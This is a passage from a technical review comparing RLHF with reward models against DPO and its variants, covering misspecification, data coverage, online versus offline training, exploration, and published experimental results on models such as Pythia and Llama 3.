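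The theorem depends on how the labels arise. In the earlier case, raters prefer C to B 73% of the time, but the optimal RLHF policy still produces C less often than B, which violates the condition. If C wins 73% of the comparisons in the data and B wins the rest, the optimal DPO policy produces C and B in the same ratio as the RLHF policy. Both methods therefore produce B more often, although raters usually prefer C.

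The two methods end in different policies in the proof by Yang and colleagues because the proof treats C as the winner every time. DPO training then pushes the implicit reward gap to grow without limit, while the proof calculates the RLHF optimum from the true reward, which is finite. A reward model trained on those one-sided labels would have the same problem as DPO. Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds constraints that favour the preferred response outright. This may be a better goal than the usual RLHF objective, but it is a different one.

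Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, under mild assumptions, that if the reference is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO, IPO and similar losses can't improve the policy where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference is ideal. These losses apply the same regularisation to every prompt, and moving the policy away from the reference can almost always reduce them further.

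Exact RLHF does this too. It multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ on every prompt, which leaves them unchanged only where all responses have the same reward. If 73% of raters prefer one of two responses and the reference produces it 73% of the time, RLHF at $\beta=1$ raises that to 88%. This is damage if the policy should reproduce the spread of raters' opinions, as Hu and colleagues have in mind, but not if it should mostly produce the more popular response. Either way, it is no reason to expect the two methods to end in different policies.

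### DPO as a weighted projection

The small example above assumed equal numbers of comparisons of each pair. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how much depends on that assumption. With unlimited labels for each pair, DPO finds the implicit reward

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r}\ \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{y,y'}\,\|\,\hat p_{y,y'}\big),$$

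where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons of a pair, $p^*_{y,y'}$ is the true chance that $y$ wins, and $\hat p_{y,y'}$ is the chance that the implicit reward predicts. The search covers only rewards that the policy class can express. In geometrical terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of expressible rewards, and the counts decide which errors matter most.

If the true reward lies on that surface, the projection recovers it regardless of the counts, provided the compared pairs link all the responses. If the true reward lies off the surface, different counts lead to different policies, even when every label comes from the same raters.

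Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes the policy worse than it was at the start. It uses the same one-parameter policy and uniform reference, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for responses 1, 2 and 3. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The true reward of response 1 is 1 higher than that of response 3, and the policy's implicit reward is $\beta\theta$ higher. DPO therefore sets $\beta\theta=1$, which at $\beta=4$ means $\theta=0.25$. This increase in $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely, consistent with the comparisons, but it also makes response 2, the best response, less likely.

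| Policy at β = 4 | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.107 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.04 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.125 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 2.04 |

The RLHF figure comes from an approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Solving the problem exactly gives $\theta=-0.143$ and a mean reward of 2.05.

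More data would not help DPO here, because the example already assumes unlimited labels and exact optimisation. The reference policy also gives each response a probability of one third, so the failure does not come from responses that it rarely produces. The failure is also worse than likelihood displacement (Lambert calls it preference displacement), in which the winner and the loser both become less likely, because here the best response loses probability and a worse one gains it.

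RLHF succeeds in this example because its reward model can represent all three rewards. A reward model is also a weighted projection onto the rewards it can express, so if it had the same restriction as the policy, RLHF would also end at $\theta=0.25$. Two stages help only if the reward model can represent rewards that the policy's implicit reward cannot.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which gives DPO a way to represent the part of the reward that its policy class cannot express. It adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data, or two numbers per comparison. Left unconstrained, these numbers could explain every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

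$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The condition allows only changes $\delta$ to the reward that leave the first step of reward maximisation from the reference policy unchanged. When $\beta$ is large, two rewards that differ by such a $\delta$ have approximately the same RLHF optimum. AuxDPO can then use $\delta$ to fit the comparisons without moving the policy away from that optimum.

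In the three-response example, the gradients of the log-probabilities at $\theta=0$ are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition becomes $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The extra numbers can raise responses 1 and 2 together relative to response 3, which $\theta$ alone cannot do, but the difference between responses 1 and 2 depends only on $\theta$. Response 2 earns 1 more than response 1, so $2\beta\theta=-1$. At $\beta=4$ that gives $\theta=-0.125$, the same as the approximate RLHF solution. The fit to the comparisons is now exact, so $\theta$ no longer depends on how many there are of each pair.

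Gopalan and colleagues tested this with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each remaining pair. DPO lowered the mean reward from 2.00 to 1.90, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.20 with $\theta=-0.5$. DPO's result matches what its loss gives at $\beta=1$, where the large-$\beta$ approximation is poor and the exact RLHF optimum is about $\theta=-1$, with a mean reward of 2.42. AuxDPO therefore moves $\theta$ in the right direction, but only about half of the way to the RLHF optimum.

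They also fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to chemistry. One set of models was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and the other on different questions from MMLU-Pro. DPOP is a variant of DPO that adds a penalty to stop the winning response from losing probability.

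| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A separate test measured how often the models scored a correct or preferred response higher than an alternative. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was generally larger when training and test data came from different sources.

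These are sizeable gains, but the experiments don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it was designed to reach. They also don't show that the gains came from correcting misspecification, because a free number for each response could also compensate for labelling mistakes, which would help even if the policy class were large enough. For large models, AuxDPO enforces its condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and the gradients this requires take extra memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

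### Why a policy has more to learn than a reward model

The four cases treat the two classes symmetrically, but Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so to be optimal it has to account for how each token affects the rest of the response. The best probability for the next token is

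$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $q^*$ is a token-level value function. For the last token, $q^*$ equals the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token it is

$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\big],$$

where $s$ is the token that follows. Each value thus depends on how the reference would continue, right to the end of the response.

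Suppose $\beta=1$ and a response can start with token A or token B. Responses that start with B always earn a reward of 1, while those that start with A earn 3 if they end well and 0 if they end badly. If the reference policy ends well 10% of the time after A, the value of A is $\log(0.1e^3+0.9)=1.07$, barely above B's value of 1. If it ends well half the time, the value of A rises to 2.36, and the optimal policy should increase the odds of A over B to almost four times those under the reference. The rewards for finished responses are the same in both cases, so a perfect reward model would be too.

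This helps explain Swamy and colleagues' puzzle. A reward model adds no information about human judgement, but the function it has to learn may be much simpler than the one DPO has to learn from the same comparisons. This difference also explains how developers can sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy.

Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which this difference affects how many comparisons each method needs, even though both classes are realisable. Each response has two tokens, and the model describes each token by $d$ numerical features. The first token's reward is sparse because it depends on only $k$ of these features. The value function isn't sparse, because it adds the expected contribution of the second token, which is designed so that it can depend on all $d$ features. Shi and colleagues fix the second token's parameters at their correct values, so both methods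 only have to learn about the first token.

With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the estimated reward differences is of order $d/n$ for DPO and at most of order $k\log d/n$ for a reward model restricted to $k$ features. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 50$ are relevant, $k\log d$ is about 345, so the reward model's error would be roughly a third of DPO's if the unstated constants were equal. This moderate advantage shrinks slowly as $d$ grows if the percentage of relevant features stays fixed.

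The theorem also applies less widely in practice than these formulas suggest. Achieving the $k\log d/n$ rate requires finding the best set of $k$ features, which can mean searching an enormous number of combinations. A method that is practical to compute is only guaranteed a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO cannot do better than $d/n$ applies once $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million comparisons for 1,000 features, and at that size DPO's own guarantee is stronger than the practical method's. The advantage over DPO is therefore proved only for the exhaustive search. Ordinary reward model training uses neither estimator, and the theorem does not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

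### Tests on a small language model

To test the four cases, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and quality of chatbot answers. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward, so they could measure it exactly. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output layer.

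The results matched the predictions. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to their reward model being more restricted than their policy. When both are strong, the methods share an optimum in theory, but RLHF gained a clear advantage as the researchers raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4. They had predicted this too, because online DPO's training signal departs further from the RLHF objective when rewards are large.

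The experiments test the theory less directly than they appear to. All four used online DPO as the direct method and gave it exact preference probabilities, computed from the true reward, on the policy's latest responses. The weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset, so its disadvantage reflects older, less informative feedback as well as limited capacity. The RLHF runs replaced PPO with a more stable regression loss, and online DPO sampled both responses from the current policy instead of using the theory's PILAF sampler.

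A second set of experiments compared a reward model with DPO's implicit reward, each trained on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. Raters had labelled the pairs for overall quality in one dataset and for safety in the other. The reward model did better on both, particularly with fewer pairs, as the sparse-reward argument predicts. But the experiments measured the quality of the reward estimate, not of the final policy, and they do not show that sparsity caused the difference.

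Both methods in that comparison used the same learning rate, 0.0001, and Shi and colleagues did not tune their settings extensively. DPO usually needs a much lower learning rate than a reward model, so the shared setting may have disadvantaged DPO. The model was also small and old, and text was capped at 256 tokens. The gap could be narrower for larger models, because they can represent more policies, and wider for longer responses, because they make the value function harder to learn.

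## Which responses must the comparisons cover, and does fresh feedback help?

Responses that nobody compared can also lead two-stage RLHF and DPO to different policies. Suppose the reference policy gives a prompt's three possible responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Raters compared only responses 1 and 2, and preferred response 1 in 75% of cases. At $\beta=1$, any policy that makes response 1 three times as likely as response 2 minimises the DPO loss.

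| Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 2.05 |

DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty, but its loss contains log-ratios only for the compared responses. The loss therefore does not favour the first policy over the last, even if response 3 is harmful.

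RLHF's reward model has the same gap, because the comparisons put response 1's score 1.10 above response 2's but don't determine response 3's score. RLHF reaches the last policy only if the reward model scores response 3 about 5 points above response 1. If developers keep all scores between −1 and 1, RLHF can raise response 3's probability to at most 0.29.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this contrast into theorems. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage then means that, for every policy $\pi$,

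$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

Local coverage sets a limit $C_\kappa$ on the same ratio, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\kappa$.

Global coverage is a very strong condition. Some policy puts all its probability on the response least likely under the reference, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses. For ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about $10^{47}$. In the three-response example, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ would be only 10 if the pairs came from the reference. But the comparisons left out response 3, so the ratio computed with the actual data distribution is infinite.

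Suppose a method's reward estimate has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference. For DPO, this estimate is the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. With global coverage, DPO's policy falls short of the best regularised objective by at most the order of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, Song and colleagues construct a DPO policy that is just as accurate on the reference's responses but has an objective of minus infinity. Their example has three responses, and the reference gives the third zero probability. If DPO underestimates the rewards of the first two by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.1$ their combined probability falls to 37%. The remaining 63% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

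The KL divergence is infinite here only because the reference probability is exactly zero, which a language model's output layer doesn't normally produce. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) excludes the counterexample by defining the DPO loss as infinite for policies that give such a response positive probability. The divergence can still be large when the reference probability is tiny but positive. If the reference probability of response 3 were $e^{-100}$, a policy that gave the response 63% would add about 63 nats to it.

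For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The KL divergence of the RLHF policy is then at most $2R/\beta$, so coverage within that distance is enough, and the shortfall is at most of order $C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without the limit on scores, RLHF would also fail on the same counterexample. They justify assuming a limit for RLHF but not for DPO by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded.

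### A small KL divergence is not coverage

Local coverage has to be assumed separately, because a limit on the KL divergence does not guarantee it. Suppose the reference gives some response a probability of $e^{-1000}$ and the trained policy gives it 1%. The KL divergence is about 10 nats, but the policy produces this response about $e^{995}$ times as often as the reference. A reward model could be completely wrong about this response and still have almost no average error on responses sampled from the reference.

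Developers may not notice those 10 nats. They estimate the KL divergence from samples, and a batch of 64 has roughly an even chance of missing a response with a probability of 1%. They also often clip extreme log-ratios to stabilise training. Clipping at 10 would cut this response's contribution from 10 nats to 0.1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) includes this clipping error in its analysis, and more samples do not remove it.

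Exactly optimising a bounded reward provides a kind of coverage. The RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, which rules out the 1% response above at any ordinary $\beta$. These bounds hold for the exact optimum, but a partly trained network can have the same KL divergence without satisfying them. They are also loose when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.1$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000.

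### HyPO

HyPO, the hybrid that Song and colleagues propose, adds the missing KL term to DPO and estimates it from the current policy's own unlabelled responses. The method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added penalty. In the three-response example, even a tiny $\lambda$ breaks the tie between the policies, and HyPO settles near (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network, but it does give up DPO's saving on generation.

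Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and Pythia models of two sizes.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The results for general chat were more mixed. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

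HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below those reported for PPO in earlier work, so controlling the KL divergence doesn't explain all of RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may also generalise better, which would fit the sparse-reward argument above.

### Learning about responses nobody compared

So far, responses have been treated as unrelated, but real models share parameters across responses, so comparing two responses also affects a third. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model that describes each response by two numbers: (1, 0) for response 1, (½, ½) for response 2 and (0, 1) for response 3. Their printed reward weights seem to be in the wrong order, but the argument works with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons of responses 1 and 2 alone show a difference of 4.5. The step from response 2 to response 3 is the same as the step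 from response 1 to response 2, so a linear reward must rise by another 4.5. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, both RLHF and DPO then give response 3 a probability of about 99%, although no rater saw it.

Both compared responses lose probability here, as they should. Whether the preference displacement that Lambert describes does harm therefore depends on where the probability goes. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, the comparisons covered only half the responses. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, which was in the other half. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but without any information about which of them were good.

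Feature coverage is therefore much easier to achieve than coverage of every text, but it is harder to check in a large network, because nobody knows in advance which features the network will use to generalise.

### New samples and new labels

An "online" method may collect new responses, new preference labels or both, and RLHF usually collects only the responses.

New samples allow a method to measure the current policy's KL divergence and to optimise against the reward model's predictions for responses the policy generates. They add no information about what people want. In the three-response example, sampling would show that the probability of response 3 had risen from 10% to 96%, but not whether the response was good.

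New human labels can settle that. For example, if response 1 beats response 3 in 88% of new comparisons, the DPO loss has a single minimum, at about (0.73, 0.24, 0.02). Labels from another language model can also add information, along with that model's mistakes.

The choice of pairs matters too, because it determines how often response 3 is compared with one of the others. This happens in 18% of pairs when both responses come from the reference, and in 48% when both come from the policy (0.45, 0.15, 0.40). It happens in only 8% when both come from the policy (0.03, 0.01, 0.96), because both are then usually response 3. Drawing one response from that policy and the other from the reference raises the figure to 87%. Several of the algorithms below pair their samples this way.

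### What an old reward model can cost

Tang, Chen and He calculate how far a reward model's error can grow when the prompts or the policy change. If its root-mean-square error on its training distribution is $e$, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most

$$e\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_{\pi}\,\|\,D_{\mathrm{train}})},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and responses behind the reward model, $D_\pi$ is the one the new policy produces, and $\chi^2$ is a measure of distance that weights large probability ratios heavily. The square root is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy.

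For a reward model trained on the reference's responses, the policy factor is 1.4 for (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) and 3.0 for (0.03, 0.01, 0.96). If coding questions were 2% of the labelled prompts but are half of those in use, the prompt factor is 3.6 and the combined factor for the second policy is about 11. With rewards between 0 and 1, a training error of 0.05 could then become an average error of up to 0.54.

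This is a worst case, and a reward model that generalises well may do far better. Developers can't compute $e$ exactly because they never observe the true reward. If the training data left out response 3, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Sampling more responses from the policy wouldn't reduce the factor unless developers also labelled some of them and retrained the reward model, which could.

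### How the KL penalty speeds up learning

In standard theory, learning from trial and error takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough for the KL-regularised objective when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

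The rate is faster because a policy's shortfall from the regularised optimum is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which grows with the square of a small error in the estimated rewards. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference, their true reward difference is 1 and $\beta=1$, then overestimating the difference by 0.2 gives a shortfall of 0.0037, and overestimating it by 0.1 gives 0.0010. Four times as many comparisons typically halve the error in the estimated rewards, and so cut the shortfall to about a quarter. Without the penalty, the policy must choose one response outright, and a tiny error in the estimated rewards of two nearly equal responses can reverse the choice.

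When feedback arrives during training, theorists measure regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that later work showed regret under the KL penalty grows only with $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in the standard setting. After a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14, ignoring constant factors. Other work obtained the $1/\varepsilon$ rate from fixed data under single-policy coverage, which requires the data to represent only one target policy well.

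These results still relied on the usual ways of handling uncertainty. Online algorithms use optimism, adding a bonus for responses whose rewards are uncertain, and offline algorithms use pessimism, subtracting a penalty instead. Both are hard to compute for large models. χPO, a later variant of DPO, uses a stronger penalty for a similar purpose. Wu and colleagues proved that neither optimism nor pessimism is necessary for these rates. Their greedy algorithm fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, finds the optimal regularised policy for that model and samples from it, pairing each response with one from the reference policy. The proof also covers general preferences, where no single score exists.

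Greedy sampling works because the regularised optimum leaves every response some probability, so the algorithm keeps collecting evidence about all of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, each response keeps at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. For response 3 in the example, this lower bound is 3.7% at $\beta=1$ and about one in 220,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

The constants grow accordingly. For Bradley-Terry preferences and fixed data, the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues prove sufficient is

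$$n \ge \frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ measures how well the data cover pairs from the reference, $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The first factor is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and about 80 billion at $\beta=0.1$. The requirement may be far from tight, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential is necessary. Their simulations, in which greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimism, used $\beta=1$ and six possible responses. They say little about the weak penalties common in language model training.

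### Learning the policy or finding the best response

All of these rates measure progress towards the regularised optimum, which may often write inferior responses. In this report's first three-response example, the optimum at $\beta=1$ wrote the best response only 56% of the time, as would a policy with no regret.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) separates this target from the simpler one of ranking the best response first. Under the paper's assumptions, the simpler target takes only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons from fixed data, and the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a constant however long it runs. Errors in the reward model's scores don't affect this measure as long as the model ranks the best response first.

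The result requires the best response to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, under every reward function the model might learn. That is plausible for a short list of distinct answers but doubtful for free text, where changing a comma can produce a response of nearly equal quality. The result also requires finding the top-scoring response among all possible texts, which sampling a few dozen candidates does not guarantee.

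### How on-policy labels improve their own coverage

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied how coverage changes when online DPO uses a newly labelled batch in each round. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy moves closer to the optimum. Its responses then cover the optimum better, so the next batch is more informative.

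Let $C$ be the worst coverage constant at the start, measured through features, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the permitted error in the policy's parameters. Learning only from the reference's responses takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO takes about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ now limits the size of the parameters. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, learning only from the reference's responses takes 100,000 comparisons and online DPO takes about 3,900. Online DPO still has a minimum batch size set by poor initial coverage, and in the worst case $C$ itself grows exponentially with $R$. The proof assumes a realisable policy, Bradley-Terry raters and labels that reflect the true preferences.

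In these experiments, a reward model supplied the labels. On Reddit summaries, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes over the first round's data levelled off and then got worse. On general chat, three rounds of online DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. The online runs in the summary test used five times as many labelled pairs, so their gain can't be attributed to better coverage alone.

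Kim and colleagues also warn against replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round. If every round fully optimises the same reward with the same $\beta$, then $K$ rounds multiply the original reference probabilities by $e^{Kr/\beta}$ before normalisation. This has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, so the policy drifts towards always giving the top-scoring response. In their chat experiment, REBEL, an algorithm that updates its reference this way, performed best in the third of five rounds.

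### When to explore deliberately

New labels cannot help with a response that the policy never generates. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail for this reason even with perfect feedback. Their example has only two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never generates the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best objective value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

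A weak penalty makes the rare response worth finding. If the reference model produces it once in 270,000 samples, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of 12.5 nats from the reference, so the penalty at $\beta=0.01$ is only 0.125. This is consistent with the results on greedy sampling, whose guarantees also weaken exponentially as $\beta$ falls.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to online DPO. Each round pairs a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y$ from the reference, and the next policy minimises

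$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) \;+\; \text{the DPO loss on all pairs so far},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference already writes. It is a form of optimism: the implicit reward of $\tilde y$ equals its reward minus $\beta\log Z$, and $\beta\log Z$ is the highest value any policy could reach under that reward. Lowering $\log\pi(\tilde y)$ therefore favours reward functions under which something much better than the familiar responses exists. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO can find a near-optimal policy without good coverage from the reference, provided the problem meets certain conditions that make exploration feasible. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other online versions of DPO with less preference data.

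XPO and HyPO treat a response missing from the comparisons in opposite ways. In the example at the start of this section, HyPO keeps response 3 close to its reference probability of 0.10, while XPO's bonus raises that probability so that raters will see the response. Raising an untested response's probability is reasonable only if raters label it before anyone relies on the policy. Even then, most text that is unlikely under the reference is useless, so exploration depends on the model generalising well enough to try promising responses first. Exploration is most worthwhile when $\beta$ is small, good responses are rare under the reference and raters can recognise them.

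## Which works better in head-to-head tests, and what do developers use?

In theory, each method should win under some conditions, so it matters which conditions real training resembles. Many published comparisons are hard to use for this because they change the optimiser, the data and the reward model together. Swamy and colleagues removed one of these differences by using DPO's loss in every run. The offline runs used human comparisons, while the online runs used the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

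They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged their summaries of 600 posts, and online training did better at every model size. Online training's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when they varied the number of comparisons.

The online and offline runs took the same number of steps, so extra training doesn't explain the online models' advantage. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, and by more than a second pass over the human comparisons did, with no new human labels. The online models also did better on a measure that combines the likelihood of the human choices with a KL penalty and needs no judge, so they hadn't merely learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

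### Which explanations survive?

Better regularisation could explain why online methods outperform offline ones, since offline DPO does not control the KL divergence on responses outside its dataset. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because adding an explicit KL term, as HyPO does, doesn't close it, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks with no reference policy. They also note that their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This is limited evidence, because the regulariser acts only on the training pairs, which differed between the runs.

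On-policy sampling is harder to rule out. The samples add no information about what people want, but redundant data can still make a solution easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make it easier to solve a Sudoku that already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data. This barely changed win rates, though the first batch of samples may still have helped.

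Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data, such as the human comparisons, which covered responses from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which every response came from the fine-tuned starting model and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, which counts against this explanation.

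But when online DPO began from the starting model, it now only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods were learning from the same model's responses. The result suggests that much of the original gap came from which model wrote the responses in the pairs, not from the reward model itself. However, the test used GPT-4o as both labeller and judge, which favours the method that learns directly from its labels.

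Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, the idea that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. On this account, the comparisons are enough to find a fairly simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches all policies. The sparse-reward theorem of Shi and colleagues describes a special case of this idea.

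Some of the evidence is indirect. Separate reward models were better than implicit rewards at predicting held-out human choices and at picking the best of several responses. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one the same size as the policy, as one would expect if judging summaries is easier than writing them.

### Shrinking the gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where writing an answer is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53, and the advantage of online training shrank to about one percentage point.

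In the other, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a reference summary appear in the right order. A model that can compute this score must in effect have learned the reference summary, so it could write that summary out directly. Online DPO did not improve results here, while a second pass of offline DPO improved them slightly.

Both results fit the prediction, but each test changed other things too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A learned reward model may also be bad at predicting overlap with a text that isn't in its input. The hypothesis implies that the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, but it didn't shrink over the range they tried, which they suggest is because the dataset is still much too small. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation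 than against the others.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific reason for the difference in accuracy. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Two responses that mean the same thing usually have similar representations, so training on one also changes the score of the other. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the particular tokens in a response. Training that raises the implicit reward of "The trial found no benefit" may leave the reward of a French translation unchanged or even lower it, because the translation shares almost none of the same tokens.

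They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The separate reward models were usually more accurate on ordinary test responses and on paraphrased or translated ones, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code. Implicit rewards therefore generalise less well to new wording, but not necessarily to new subjects.

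Razin and colleagues also reject a simple version of the generation-verification explanation, in which implicit rewards are inaccurate because the policy has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta=1$, a model that is right once in a million attempts would be right at most 2.7 times in a million. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit rises to about 2% of attempts, though the policy need not reach it.

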